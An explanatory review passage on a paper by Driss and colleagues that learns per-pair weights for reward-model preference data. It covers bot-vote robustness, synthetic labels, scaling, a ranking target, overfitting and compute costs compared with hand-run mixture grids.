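To test the method on bad data, Driss and colleagues mixed 10,000 votes that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or adversarial users with between 10,000 and 100,000 human votes. Without weighting, the flagged votes could raise the Expert loss, especially when they made up a large share of the data. Weighting restored performance in almost all cases, and the flagged pairs' weights gradually fell even though the method had no access to the flags. A developer who has the flags can delete those pairs, so the method is more useful for bad votes that nobody has caught.

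The synthetic labels came from Gemini 3 Flash, which judged the same response pairs and agreed with the human votes 68.1% of the time. Driss and colleagues compared 45,000 human labels, 110,000 Gemini labels on other pairs, and both together:

| Training labels | Expert loss without weighting | Expert loss with weighting |
|---|---|---|
| 45,000 human | Lowest of the three | Slightly behind the combination |
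| 110,000 Gemini | Poor | Much closer to human labels |
| Both | Better than Gemini alone, no better than human alone | Lowest overall |

More than tripling the data with synthetic labels gave no benefit until the method could weight some of those labels more than others. The test consists of Arena votes, so it somewhat favours human labels. Unweighted Gemini labels might have looked better on a test with verified answers.

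Weights can reduce a wrong label's influence to zero, but they can't reverse the label, which worked better for the *Skywork-Reward-V2* team.

#### Larger models and new pairs

The search takes too much compute to repeat on a large model, so Driss and colleagues learned weights with the 0.5-billion-parameter model and then used them unchanged to train models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The training set had 45,000 human votes and 5,000 STEM pairs. Both individual weights and the text-based rule gave a lower STEM loss than equal weights at every size. The rule still helped when they applied it to the full set of human votes, most of which they hadn't used to learn it.

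It isn't clear how much of this gain required weights for individual pairs. A tenth of the training set came from the same sources as the test data, and a developer could have given that tenth more weight by hand. Driss and colleagues compared their method with equal weights, selection, one-step differentiation and fine-tuning on the target pairs, but not with tuned source weights.

#### A target other than the loss

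Weights can be chosen to optimize a different target from the loss used in training. In one experiment, researchers wanted a reward model whose average scores would rank language models in the same order as human votes. They chose weights using a smooth version of the rank correlation as the target, while still training the reward model on the Bradley–Terry loss. Over nine splits, each with different language models held out, the median correlation was 0.83 without weighting, 0.88 with weights chosen for the usual loss and 0.95 with weights chosen for ranking. Training directly on the ranking measure did worse than ordinary training, with a correlation of 0.33 compared with 0.54 on a single split.

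This is the closest the paper comes to a practical use of the scores, but the use is evaluating language models, not training them. In the DPO experiment by Frick and colleagues, a reward model's ability to rank whole language models was almost uncorrelated with the quality of the policy it helped train.

### How far to trust these results

Most of the evidence is measured in log loss, which can fall even when the model ranks every pair the same way. Suppose a model is right on 70% of pairs and always scores the two responses 0.2 apart. Its loss is 0.658. If the gaps widen to 0.85 and every ranking stays the same, the loss falls to 0.611. Some of the STEM gain could come from wider gaps alone, which would not change best-of-N results. Accuracy on the same test pairs would show whether the rankings improved.

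Driss and colleagues trained no policies with their reward models. Their lower loss on held-out pairs is weak evidence that the reward models would work better in PPO, since an 18.8-point benchmark gain in the Tulu 2.5 experiments didn't improve the policy. They also tested the STEM weights only on STEM pairs, so those weights may have harmed performance on chat or safety. A developer who needs a general reward model should include every important domain in the target set and check each category's score separately.

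The paper's theoretical results support the general idea but not the algorithm. They apply to linear regression and assume that the method can find the best possible subset of the training data. Under those conditions, choosing that subset can remove a small systematic labelling error that fine-tuning on a few target examples can't.

The researchers also have an interest in the outcome. Four of the seven list Arena as an affiliation, and the other three list a company called Hiddenweights. Arena supplied the human votes, the flagged bot data and one of the two target sets. This is no reason to dismiss the results, but independent tests on other preference data would be valuable.

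### Compared with a grid run by hand

Take a pool of 155,577 pairs from six sources in five domains. The methods then compare as follows:

| Method | Training before the final run | What it fits to the target set | Where researchers have tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid of 20 mixtures | 20 runs | One choice among 20 | Reward models, usually with fewer mixtures |
| Regression on short runs | About 112 short runs | Six shares | Pretraining |
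| Regression on merged models | One run per source | Six shares | Pretraining |
| Excess loss | One specialist per domain | Nothing | Pretraining and DPO |
| Dataweighting, one weight per pair | Five to ten passes on a small model | 155,577 weights | Reward models up to 7 billion parameters |
| Dataweighting, text-based rule | About ten passes on a small model | 4,609 parameters | Reward models up to 7 billion parameters |

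Excess loss probably needs the least extra compute. If each specialist trains once on its own data, together they process each pair once, which takes about as much compute as one run on the full pool.

Dataweighting takes more compute per pass than ordinary training because it also computes the metagradient. On 77,000 pairs, Driss and colleagues needed 58.3 GPU-hours for the first four passes, or about 15 per pass. If compute grows with the number of pairs, ten passes over the full pool would take roughly 300 GPU-hours. That could still be far less than 20 runs of a large reward model would take, and the developer can reuse a learned rule when new data arrive. For a small reward model with three or four sources, a grid search is simpler and may well take less compute.

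The two methods differ even more in their risk of overfitting. A grid search can favour a mixture that scores well by chance, but having only 20 tries limits this risk. Dataweighting with individual weights has far more freedom to overfit. When Driss and colleagues used the full pool with the 3,000 Expert pairs as the target, the first few updates lowered the test loss, but further updates raised it while the target loss kept falling. The same happened with larger pools mixed with bot votes. With the larger STEM target, the test loss fell on almost every pass.

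They guarded against overfitting by using 100 separate pairs to choose the stopping point. A few hundred would make that choice more reliable. The final test still needs pairs not used in either step. The text-based rule is less flexible, but its 4,609 parameters still outnumber the Expert pairs.

A developer could restrict the method much further by replacing the text embeddings with a label for each pair's source, which would leave one learned weight per source. Driss and colleagues didn't try this. Alternatively, the developer could run the method as usual and then average the learned pair weights within each source. If the averages are 1.5 for code and 0.6 for chat, the developer can multiply the current shares by those factors and add the resulting mixture to the grid, where it is tested on the same benchmarks and seeds as the hand-chosen mixtures.
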